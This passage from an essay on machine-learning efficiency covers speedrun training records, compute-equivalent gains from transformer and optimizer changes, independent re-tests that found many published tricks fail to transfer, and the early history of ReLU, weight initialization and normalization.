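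Hardware is fixed within the contest, but it has improved outside it. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and Karpathy reached a slightly better score for about $73 in January 2026. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, he attributes the lower cost to better processors, software, algorithms and data.

### Records since March 2026

Individual gains had become small by then. In the list of records in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), no change between January 2025 and the 67.56-second record cut the time by more than 8.1 percent, and most cut it by less than 2 percent. The run that set the next record took 39.9 seconds and combined a simplified calculation of the output probabilities early in training, 8-bit arithmetic, fewer layers, a new optimizer and an 84.6-million-row table of short token sequences.

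On October 28, 2026, Herman Brunborg published a training run that took 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the original 45 minutes. He used the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On rare passages, such as excerpts from *Moby-Dick*, the hints lowered the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19, but most of the total gain came from everyday phrases.

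Tables like this were the standard language model before neural networks, so the idea was available long before 2017. Its value for large models is less clear. The table covers about fifty times as much text as the whole training run of early 2025, so the small model can use text it never trains on. A large model trains on most of the text its developers have and memorises more of it than a small model does.

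### Which changes reached large models

SwiGLU and rotary encoding spread furthest. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM used both in 2022, and so do the Llama models. Squared ReLU is less common in large models, although Nvidia used it in Nemotron-4 340B. Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Zhipu AI's 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.5 use query-key normalization.

Muon is the only speedrun invention that METR classes as a breakthrough, meaning new research that others adopted widely. Moonshot AI tested it on larger models in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) and found that it needed about half as much computation as AdamW. Some weights grew too large over long runs, but weight decay fixed this. Ordinary weight decay did more harm than good in the speedrun, because the runs ended before large weights became a problem.

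Moonshot then used Muon to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and Zhipu AI used it for GLM-4.5. Muon made Kimi K2's attention scores explode, so Moonshot also scaled down the weights that produce queries and keys whenever a score passed a limit.

Many of the contest's other methods may not carry over to larger models. Jordan expects that some won't, especially those that add structure to the network, such as the cap on output scores. When he enlarged the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning for $233, about 2.5 times less than the $576 for Karpathy's version. The gain was larger on the small model, which by then was training more than three times faster than its baseline.

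Changes that help large models can also disappoint in the contest. Adding a form of hyper-connections, which DeepSeek uses in its largest models, saved 0.7 seconds in one record. A few records later, replacing them with a single stored signal from an earlier layer saved another 0.7 seconds.

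## How much was each trick worth when measured?

Speedrun contestants compare recipes by how many minutes each takes to reach a fixed loss. Researchers comparing recipes across different machines and years count arithmetic operations instead. The compute-equivalent gain of a change is the factor by which it reduces the operations needed to reach a given level of performance. If an old recipe needs 10¹⁸ operations to reach a loss of 3.5 and a new one needs 4 × 10¹⁷, the gain is 2.5.

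Small differences in loss become large differences in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers of several sizes and fitted this curve, where C is the number of operations and 1.9 is an estimated floor that no model can get below:

loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

On this curve, doubling the budget C shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by only 6 percent, which is a drop of 0.21 for a model with a loss of 5.3. A trick that lowers the same model's loss by 0.05 helps as much as a 17 percent larger budget, so its gain is 1.17.

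### One part at a time

Gundlach's team started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older or alternative version, and retuned the learning rate. They then compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

| Newer part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block | RMSNorm after each block | 1.87 |
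| AdamW | SGD with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sine and cosine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GELU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm before each block | Layer normalization before each block | 1.09 |
| Any of three common learning-rate schedules | Either of the other two | under 1.05 |

The AdamW figure was measured under nearly the best conditions for SGD. The team used minibatches of 64, as Srećković and colleagues recommend, and found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD on minibatches above 128. Other groups' estimates for rotary encoding range from 10 to 70 percent. The gain probably depends on text length, and these models process only 128 tokens at a time.

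The models were also very weak. A loss of 5.3 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.5 percent, compared with 4 percent at the speedrun's target. The paper's settings imply that the 3.6-million-parameter network was about 64 units wide and four layers deep, with almost nine-tenths of its parameters in the token embedding table. Tricks that help signals survive many layers are of little use in a network this shallow.

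### Why the gains don't multiply

If each change saved compute independently, the gains would multiply. The team built a "Retro" transformer that reverted the activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule at once. Based on the separate measurements, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was measured at 1.33 times.

Some of that gap comes from how the team measured. The 1.33 is the distance between two curves, each fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs, which is probably closer to how the team measured the single changes, gives 2.7. That is still below 3.55, but by much less.

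The rest probably reflects how the parts depend on each other. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then drive worse than the Model T did. Suppose two changes double efficiency together but have no effect separately. Removing either one from the finished recipe halves its efficiency, so each ablation measures a factor of 2, and multiplying the two results gives 4 when the real gain is 2.

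Ablations can also understate a trick's worth when either of two tricks is enough on its own. In De and Smith's 100-layer networks, training worked with either batch normalization or a small starting value for the multiplier on each branch, and failed with neither. Someone who started with both and removed one at a time would conclude that neither was worth much. An ablation measures a trick's worth within one recipe, so it doesn't measure how much the trick helped the people who first adopted it, who had a different recipe.

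### The 22,000-fold estimate

These single-digit factors are much smaller than the best-known estimate of the total gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved roughly every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a 22,000-fold gain, with the interval running from about 200-fold to 3 million-fold.

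Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and noted that no gain in their data reached even 10,000-fold. In a later post for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho conceded that the model wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Gundlach's team tried to account for the total by combining the gains from individual changes. At a loss of 5.3, their modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. They then included other papers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only some of the network's parameters. Together, these gains came to a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

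Most of the missing factor may come from scale. The transformer's loss fell faster with compute than the LSTM's, so its advantage grew from 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 to 29 times at a loss of 4.4. By the fitted curves, a 2017-style transformer's lead over the LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Extended to the budgets of 2023, about 10²² operations, the curves give this breakdown:

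| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better split of compute between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The 3.7 comes from changing the balance between model size and training text, which needs no new mathematics. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that both should grow by a factor of roughly 3. Later work traced the error in the 2020 advice partly to small test models and to a learning-rate warmup of constant length.

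Mixture-of-experts supplies about 2 of the remaining 2.6, which leaves about 1.3 for the newer activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule together.

The 3,360 estimate is fragile because it assumes the curves hold for five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs, which used about 10¹⁷ operations. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860, even with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held at its measured value. An earlier version of the same paper put the total at 6,930. The paper also notes that hardly anyone has worked on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. I trust the finding that the gap widens with compute much more than the estimate of its size.

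A gain that changes with scale also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer, where the gain is always about a factor of 2.

Before a full-size run, some developers now test whether a trick's gain grows, holds or disappears as models get larger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing every proposed change to the pretraining recipe at several model sizes. The team fitted the baseline's loss as a function of compute, L = aCᵇ + c, then calculated how much compute the baseline would need to match each modified model.

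### Better data or better recipes?

Ho and colleagues could not separate better algorithms from better training text, and neither can most studies of published models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models and found that progress shared across the industry was worth a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. That factor includes anything that improved over time, from optimizers to data. Over the same period, the compute behind the best-scoring models grew about 5,000-fold.

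Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of newer data and newer model recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public text collection, then trained new models using combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the data from 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, a collection filtered by a trained classifier. A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. With 10¹⁹ operations per model, the newer data were worth a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipes a factor of 3.7.

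Patel and Han describe the gains from recipes and data as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But the separate compute gains they report, 12.0 times and 3.7 times, don't multiply to the combined gain. The product is 44, while using the newest recipe and the newest data together gave 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over six years.

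The tests probably overstate the value of better data, because all ten consist of English prose questions, which resemble the web pages that the newer filters keep. A dataset of scientific papers, code and legal opinions did much worse than the older Reddit-linked pages. Cleaning the data may also help small models more than large ones, because small models have little room for useless text. The researchers tuned mainly the learning rate, so some recipes may have scored lower than they could have.

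In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that data quality alone gave a 2- to 4-fold gain. GPT-2 probably trained on its small dataset ten or more times, and much of the improvement since then could come from training once on more text. Gundlach also uses the speedrun's total gain of roughly 30-fold as a proxy for progress on models like GPT-2 from 2019 to 2026, or about 1.6-fold a year. That is close to the rate his team's paper implies for models of around 10¹⁸ operations, and well below Ho's estimate of nearly threefold a year.

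### The same exercise on images

Progress in image classifiers has been measured over a longer period on the same data. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known networks on ImageNet until each matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1 percent. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Hardware following Moore's law would have become about 11 times cheaper over the seven years between the two networks.

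The 44-fold gain depends on the learning rate schedule and on how long AlexNet was trained. With the usual step schedule, many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, when the learning rate fell tenfold. Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing final accuracy. AlexNet was almost fully trained after 62 of its 90 epochs, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold.

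Hernandez and Brown ran few ablations, so their estimates of how much each change contributed are rough. They attribute a factor of about 4.3 to sparser connections, 5.8 to batch normalization and residual connections together, and 1.8 to a computer search over network designs. They also cite the 14-fold speedup from the batch normalization paper, although most of it came from other changes Ioffe and Szegedy made at the same time.

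An old network trained with a new recipe shows how much of the progress had nothing to do with network design. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, took the 50-layer residual network of 2015 and changed only its training:

| Recipe | Epochs | Training image size | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2015 | 90 | 224 × 224 | 75.3% |
| New, short | 100 | 160 × 160 | 78.1% |
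| New, medium | 300 | 224 × 224 | 79.8% |
| New, long | 600 | 224 × 224 | 80.4% |

The medium recipe's accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points across 100 random seeds, so chance can't explain the improvement. Longer training explains only part of it. The short recipe trained on smaller images, which take about half as much computation each, so it used only about 57 percent of the original's compute and still gained 2.8 points. The new recipes combined warmup, a cosine schedule, a different optimizer and loss, and blends of two training images. Andrej Karpathy reproduced a 1989 digit-reading network at its original size and cut its error by 60 percent with modern training methods.

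*Revisiting ResNets* (2021) reports a similar gain, from 79.0 to 82.2 percent, from training methods alone. A new design compared with a network trained on the 2015 recipe therefore gets credit for six years of better training. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, addressed this by first retraining the old residual network with newer methods, then changing its structure step by step. Training both networks with the same recipe isn't entirely fair either. Wightman's team found that their 300-epoch recipe suited one image transformer better than the 600-epoch recipe that was best for the residual network.

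### When no multiplier exists

A compute-equivalent gain can be measured only if both methods reach the same performance. If the older one never does, the gain is undefined, or loosely speaking infinite. Gundlach's team avoided this by choosing a loss that every version could reach, and Hernandez and Brown did so by choosing AlexNet's accuracy. An easy target makes the comparison possible, but it leaves out performance levels that only the newer method can reach.

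When Hernandez and Brown removed batch normalization from ShuffleNet, an efficient image network from 2017, the network didn't learn at all. They suspected that careful starting weights would have fixed this, which would again make the value of one trick depend on the presence of another.

Counting operations also leaves out changes that make large training runs possible. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules save few operations but make training more stable. Flash Attention saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Patel and Han think that making large runs possible was the main contribution of model research after 2019, and that their factor of 3.7 therefore undervalues it. Their version of the GPT-3 recipe had gradient spikes on one of the datasets, even at a tiny fraction of GPT-3's size.

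None of the ablations on the small transformer removed the residual connections, and a single number for them would mean little because their value depends on depth. In He's ImageNet experiments, residual connections barely helped at 18 layers, so their multiplier there would be close to 1. At 34 layers, even tripling the training steps didn't make up for leaving them out.

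## Which published tricks failed when others tested them?

The tricks measured so far are ones that caught on, but many more did not. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) listed over a hundred optimizers and more than 20 families of learning-rate schedules for deep learning. Papers that propose a method almost always report a gain over the existing one. When other researchers repeated such comparisons under equal conditions, most of the gains shrank or disappeared.

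### Tuning only the new method

By 2016, newer recurrent networks seemed to predict the next word better than the LSTM. They included the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by an automated search through thousands of candidates. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared all three designs using the same number of parameters and the same automatic tuning program, which adjusted the learning rate, dropout, weight decay and a few other settings. The models were scored by perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would leave a model just as uncertain, so a lower score is better.

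| Design, about 24 million parameters | Penn Treebank, as published | Penn Treebank, equal tuning | Wikitext-2, equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, performed best on both text datasets. Tuning improved it by almost 11 points and the highway network by only 3. Melis and colleagues think the highway network's designers had already tuned their model more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM, which is hard to avoid when developing a model.

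Unequal tuning can create a gain out of nothing. Suppose someone adds a change to Adam that has no effect at all. Both versions then have the same loss at every learning rate:

| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 | 0.0048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, Adam | 3.58 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 3.58 |
| Loss, "improved" Adam | 3.58 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 3.58 |

The inventor tries all five learning rates with the new version and reports 3.50. For ordinary Adam, the inventor copies the rate of 0.0003 from an earlier paper and gets 3.58. On the curve that Gundlach's team fitted, Adam would need 1.7 times as much computation to close that gap, so a change that does nothing appears to save 40 percent of the compute. This can happen to an honest inventor, because a new method has no established settings and has to be tuned, while the old method comes with settings that look standard.

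*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined the AdamW settings from GPT-3, which many optimizer papers had used as their baseline for language models of about 100 million parameters. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. The papers that introduced the optimizers Sophia, MARS and Cautious AdamW all used the GPT-3 settings, and each claimed a twofold speedup.

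Giving both methods identical settings can still handicap one of them. Wen's team found that AdamW works best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while Lion, an optimizer that moves every weight by the same amount, works best with about 0.6.

### Stopping the baseline too early

A baseline can also lose because its learning rate is still high when the methods are compared. Suppose a new method skips some layers, so each step takes 30 percent less time. Both methods train for 100,000 steps on a cosine schedule and end with about the same loss, the new one after 70 hours and the baseline after 100. At hour 70, the new method looks far better because the baseline has only reached step 70,000, where its learning rate is still 21 percent of the peak and its weights are still fluctuating around their best values. But a baseline scheduled for 70,000 steps would also have finished by then, perhaps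 with the same loss.

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, found this mistake in four of the papers whose methods they re-tested. They gave every method a fixed budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours on one graphics processor and timed the schedule to end with the budget. One experiment used T5, a Google language model, and scored how closely its answers matched reference answers after further training on varied written instructions (higher is better):

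| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, AdamW | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Lion | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Layer stacking trains a shallow network first, then copies its layers to make a deeper one. It helped a lot when training lasted six hours but not when it lasted 24. Sophia, which adjusts its steps using estimates of the loss's curvature, didn't speed up training of Google's BERT model, even when Kaddour and colleagues ignored the time spent on those estimates. They also re-tested two methods that train only on the most informative examples, and neither beat the baseline on new text after 24 hours.

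These results are stronger evidence about the schedule mistake than about Lion and Sophia. Both optimizers were unstable in the team's BERT code until the team changed the number format, and scores in one set of Lion runs varied by 14 points. An expert in either method might have gotten better results.

### Lucky runs

Training the same network twice with different random starting weights gives different results, so a small gain can come from luck. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter language model three times. The three runs averaged 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent on 12 tests, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. They then tested 19 published changes, most of them with a single run. If none of the changes had any effect, the best would have beaten the baseline by about 0.4 points on average,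 and the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent significance test would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 percent.

The largest study of this problem in optimizers, by Schmidt and colleagues, compared 15 popular optimizers on eight tasks, with four learning-rate schedules and four amounts of tuning. In all, they did 53,760 runs, including repeats of the best settings with ten random seeds. No optimizer won consistently, and newer ones did not reliably beat Adam. Trying several optimizers at their default settings worked about as well as tuning one. The differences between optimizers were about as large as those between re-tuned or repeated runs of a single optimizer, and Schmidt and colleagues warn that the field is "in danger of being drowned by noise".

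That warning was fair for the methods tested, but the study used small tasks, mostly image problems, and no transformers. All 15 optimizers adjust each weight separately, so the study left out the matrix-based methods that did best in several later comparisons.

### One codebase, one dataset, one size

Some gains are real where the inventor measured them but don't appear elsewhere. The clearest evidence comes from a team at Google that included Noam Shazeer, the author of the SwiGLU paper. As Narang, Chung and colleagues reported in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), they put dozens of published changes into one codebase and trained a 223-million-parameter transformer with each. They kept the tuning settings fixed, apart from switching two methods to Adam because it suited them better. The baseline already had normalization before each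 block. These are some of the results:

| Change | Loss on new text | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.838 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 3.53 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 3.68 |
| Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design | 1.758 | 3.18 |
| Evolved Transformer, from an automated search | 1.863 | 3.09 |
| Universal Transformer, which reuses one block | 2.053 | 0.88 |
| Fixup | 2.067 | 2.95 |

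Most of the changes Narang's team tested did not help. Those that did were usually small, like SwiGLU and RMSNorm, or added parameters or computation. Several other changes that helped, including the Switch Transformer, came from the codebase the team used for the test. Their inventors had presumably tuned them to its other settings, an advantage that methods from elsewhere lacked.

Faulty implementations or poor tuning could explain some of the failures. The team asked the inventors of 12 methods to check its code, and all six who replied confirmed it. The team also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on the first attempt, and the best still had a loss of 2.265, compared with 2.182 for the baseline after the same amount of training. But this tests tuning for only one method. Fixed settings favour the baseline, whereas tuning only the new method favours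 the new method, so some methods may have failed because they needed a different learning rate.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with later changes and a stronger baseline that already had SwiGLU, RMSNorm and rotary encoding. Two of their 19 changes passed a significance test that corrects for the number of changes tested:

- Softpick subtracts 1/n from each attention share, where n is the number of tokens, and sets negative results to zero. With four tokens and shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, it leaves 0.25, 0.05, 0 and 0. It raised the average score by 0.9 points.
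- HybridNorm puts normalization before the attention layer but after the feed-forward layer. It gained 0.7 points. With 3 billion parameters, all three training runs broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500, probably because normalization after a layer becomes unstable in deeper networks.

Even the case for Softpick is weaker than it looks, because the test relies on a standard deviation estimated from three runs. Directly comparing three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, and multiplying that by 19 gives 0.10, which would not pass.

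"Most don't transfer" may be slightly too harsh. Seven changes that had looked positive at 1.2 billion parameters, including query-key normalization, all beat the baseline again at 3 billion, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. All seven comparisons depend on one baseline run, but that run would have to be off by several times the usual amount to explain the gap. Several of these changes probably do help a little, though a single run can't establish how much.

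A re-test is also less informative when it doesn't copy the method faithfully. In tests by Zhao's team, hyper-connections lowered the score by 2 points and failed to train at the larger size. But the team used a simplified version that couldn't mix the streams on the way into each layer, so the result is weak evidence about the version DeepSeek uses.

A paper that reports only loss can also make a harmful change look almost harmless. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but cut the average test score by 16 points.

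The choice of dataset can have a similar effect. The automated search behind NAS judged its candidates on Penn Treebank. When Melis's team re-tested NAS, it was 1.4 points behind the LSTM on that dataset and 3.9 points behind on Wikitext-2, so its design may have suited Penn Treebank too closely.

### Which optimizers won?

Some optimizers did beat AdamW when re-tested. Wen's team compared it with ten rivals on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each one until further changes stopped helping on the smaller models. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon, Soap and Kron, which all transform whole gradient matrices, did best, but their speed fell from 1.3 or 1.4 times AdamW's on the smallest models to about 1.1 times on the largest. Moonshot found that Muon halves the computation, but its comparison used less training text per parameter than Wen's.

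Muon performed best with little training text, but Kron and Soap overtook it when models trained on eight times the usual amount. Rankings also changed within single runs as the learning rate fell, so the optimizer leading halfway through might not finish best.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, got a different ranking, with MARS and another optimizer, AdEMAMix, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to minibatch size. Semenov's most heavily tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per step, while Wen's used at least 400,000. MARS and AdEMAMix reduce gradient noise, which matters more in small minibatches. Pagliardini also co-invented AdEMAMix, so he presumably knew how to tune it well.

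The AlgoPerf competition removes many of these choices. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) designed it to break what their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, called a "cycle of hype and abandonment". Entrants submit only a training method. The organisers run it on a fixed set of tasks, such as translation, speech recognition and predicting molecular properties, and measure how long it takes to reach a target score on fixed hardware. The minibatch size is the only setting entrants can choose separately for each task.

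*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which had 18 entries and eight tasks. Among entries that could try five settings per task, the winner was Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based method that trained about 28 percent faster than a tuned relative of AdamW. Among entries that had to work without outside tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8 percent. It averages the weights during training instead of lowering the learning rate, so nobody has to choose the length of the run in advance.

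In the next round, each of the 13 entries had to use the same settings for all nine tasks. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) reported in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* that a newer version of Schedule-Free AdamW won but reached the target on only six tasks. No entry reached the target on the 50-layer residual network.

An AdEMAMix entry came second, but it had accidentally run as what was in effect ordinary AdamW with good settings. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of the gradient, which this entry was supposed to phase in over 500,000 steps. The runs lasted at most about 113,000 steps, so the slower average was hardly used. Another AdEMAMix entry that did use it came twelfth.

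Muon came sixth, which seems to contradict Wen's results. A separate experiment with 100 combinations of settings per optimizer explains much of the difference. The scores are average speeds relative to the time limit, so a score of 2 means reaching the target in about half the time allowed.

| Optimizer | Best settings for each task | Best single group of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 |
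| NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 |

Muon is the fastest for someone who can tune it for the job, but otherwise it is about level with the Adam family. A company that trains one very large model can do much of its tuning on smaller ones. A researcher with a new kind of data and a few days of computer time may reasonably stay with AdamW.

### Why publication and recognition can be years apart

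Between 2018 and about 2025, papers claimed twofold speedups for optimizers that were hardly better than a well-tuned AdamW. Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, dates from 2018, but such methods became a serious option for language models only around 2025, after the speedrun had shown that one of them, Muon, worked. The speedrun's rules require repeated runs and make each record the next baseline.

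A paper's own report of a gain is weak evidence that the change helps. Zhao's team counts about five meaningful improvements among the more than 40 changes that Narang's team tested. If every paper reports a gain, a reader who picks one of those changes at random will get a useful one about one time in eight. Independent tests improve those odds, but they take a lot of computing time. The first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors.

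A good idea can also fail a careful test. Residual connections barely helped He and colleagues' 18-layer network, so researchers who re-tested them at that depth would have counted them as a failure. For many tricks, the year someone first wrote the idea down is therefore a poor guide to when other researchers had good reason to use it.

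## Which of these ideas had appeared earlier, and who gets the credit?

Researchers had written down some form of nearly every trick by 1990:

| Trick | Earlier form | Year | Became standard | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Units in a model of the visual system | 1969 | 2010 | 41 |
| Scaled starting weights | Weights tied to a unit's number of inputs | 1989 | 2010 | 21 |
| Normalization layers | Theory favouring signals centred on zero | 1990 | 2015 | 25 |
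| Adam | A separate learning rate for each weight | 1987 | 2014 | 27 |
| Warmup | A learning rate that rises over 1,000 epochs | 1988 | 2017 | 29 |
| Residual connections | Connections that skip layers | 1988 | 2015 | 27 |

The gap measures a delay in adoption only if the early form could do the later one's job, and several could not.

### The ReLU

The ReLU formula, max(0, a), is older than backpropagation. The encyclopedia article *Rectified linear unit* traces it to Alston Householder, who used it in 1941 as an abstract description of biological neurons. Fukushima used it in a layered network, simulated on a digital computer, in *Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements* (1969). He modelled the network on the visual systems of cats and monkeys and meant it as a first step towards a machine that reads handwriting.

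Fukushima's function was the same ReLU that Nair and Hinton used in 2010, but he did not train with gradients. His later network, the neocognitron, introduced in 1980, learned "without a teacher", so no error signal travelled back through its layers. The ReLU's slope of 1 is valuable because it preserves that signal, so Fukushima had no reason to look for this benefit.

Backpropagation was available after 1986. In their 1987 paper *Learning sets of filters*, David Plaut and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that it works with any activation function whose slope is bounded. The ReLU very nearly meets this condition, since its slope is 0 or 1 everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. Hinton co-wrote the paper that made the ReLU popular 23 years later. The function existed long before it was widely adopted, though nobody seems to have shown before 2009 that it improved a network trained by backpropagation.

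### Starting weights

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) based each unit's starting weights on its number of inputs. By the mid-1990s, Thimm and Fiesler, in *High Order and Multilayer Perceptron Initialization*, listed several rules that divided the weights by the square root of that number. Bottou had one for speech data. Boers and Kuiper justified another only by saying that it worked best on their own speech recordings. Śmieja arrived at a third by reasoning, without running experiments.

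Thimm and Fiesler then tested several of the published rules on eight datasets, using tanh networks with one hidden layer. Initial weights that were too small did less damage than ones that were too large, and training failed outright only with large weights. A single fixed variance came close to the best result, so they suggested it as a default. This was sensible advice for one hidden layer, but their experiments could not show how the effects of poorly scaled weights compound in a deep network.

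The best early rule for setting initial weights is in Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), *Efficient Backprop*, which grew out of a 1996 workshop talk. It sets the weights' standard deviation to 1/√n_in and stretches the tanh so that a signal of typical size 1 leaves the unit at about the same size. This is the forward half of the derivation Glorot and Bengio published twelve years later. The 1998 rule lacked their condition for the backpropagated gradient and the factor of two for the ReLU.

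Many practitioners also got the initialization rule wrong, drawing weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, a range too narrow by a factor of √3. The summary *Xavier Initialization* (2021) shows that Glorot and Bengio used this version as their baseline. The Torch software library still included it in 2014.

That December, Chintala (2014) reported online that AlexNet reached its usual error in 50 epochs instead of 90 when he replaced its fixed initial weight scale with Torch's "1998" initialization. The researcher Sander Dieleman pointed out that the code left out the √3. Chintala replied that the developers knew about the bug but had kept it because it worked slightly better. In the same thread, Dieleman and Andrew Saxe each recommended multiplying the initial weights by √2 for ReLUs. This correction was already circulating about two months later, when Kaiming He and colleagues published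 a paper that derived it and showed that a 30-layer network needed it.

According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nobody thought of dividing the starting weights by a suitable constant until six decades after 1943, or about 2003. That is too late for the invention, since LeCun's team had such a rule in 1989, and too early for the adoption, which came with Glorot and Bengio's 2010 paper. The supplement describes a constant that keeps the next layer's numbers from growing too large, and the rules of the 1990s fit that description. The trick was adopted late, but the only part invented late was the exact constants for deep networks, which researchers worked out between 2010 and 2015.

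### Normalization

LeCun, Kanter and Solla (1990), in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, calculated the curvatures of the loss for a simple network and found a theoretical reason to prefer variables centred on zero. The lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* (Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, 2012) include an example of how much centring can matter. A unit with two inputs and no bias must output 2 for the inputs (101, 101) and 0 for (101, 99). The loss has a curvature of about 40,400 in one direction and 1 in the other, so gradient descent with a safe learning rate needs roughly 50,000 steps to cover 90 percent of the distance in the flat direction. Subtracting 100 from every input changes the examples to (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both curvatures then equal 2, and a single step can reach the answer.

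One layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the argument applies inside the network too. In the late 1990s Nicol Schraudolph proposed subtracting the average from every quantity that enters a weight's update, including the error signals and the slopes of the activation functions. This centring leaves the spread unchanged, whereas batch normalization also rescales it.

A lecturer at Willamette University came even closer to batch normalization in undated course notes. The lecturer wrote that the hidden units' outputs would ideally also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But the weights keep changing during training, which makes these statistics "rather hard to predict", so the lecturer relied on tanh to keep the outputs in a reasonable range. Earlier on the same page, the lecturer had advised that a small sample is enough to estimate the mean and spread of the network's inputs.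 Batch normalization applies that advice to the hidden units by measuring their statistics on each minibatch, which removes the need to predict them.

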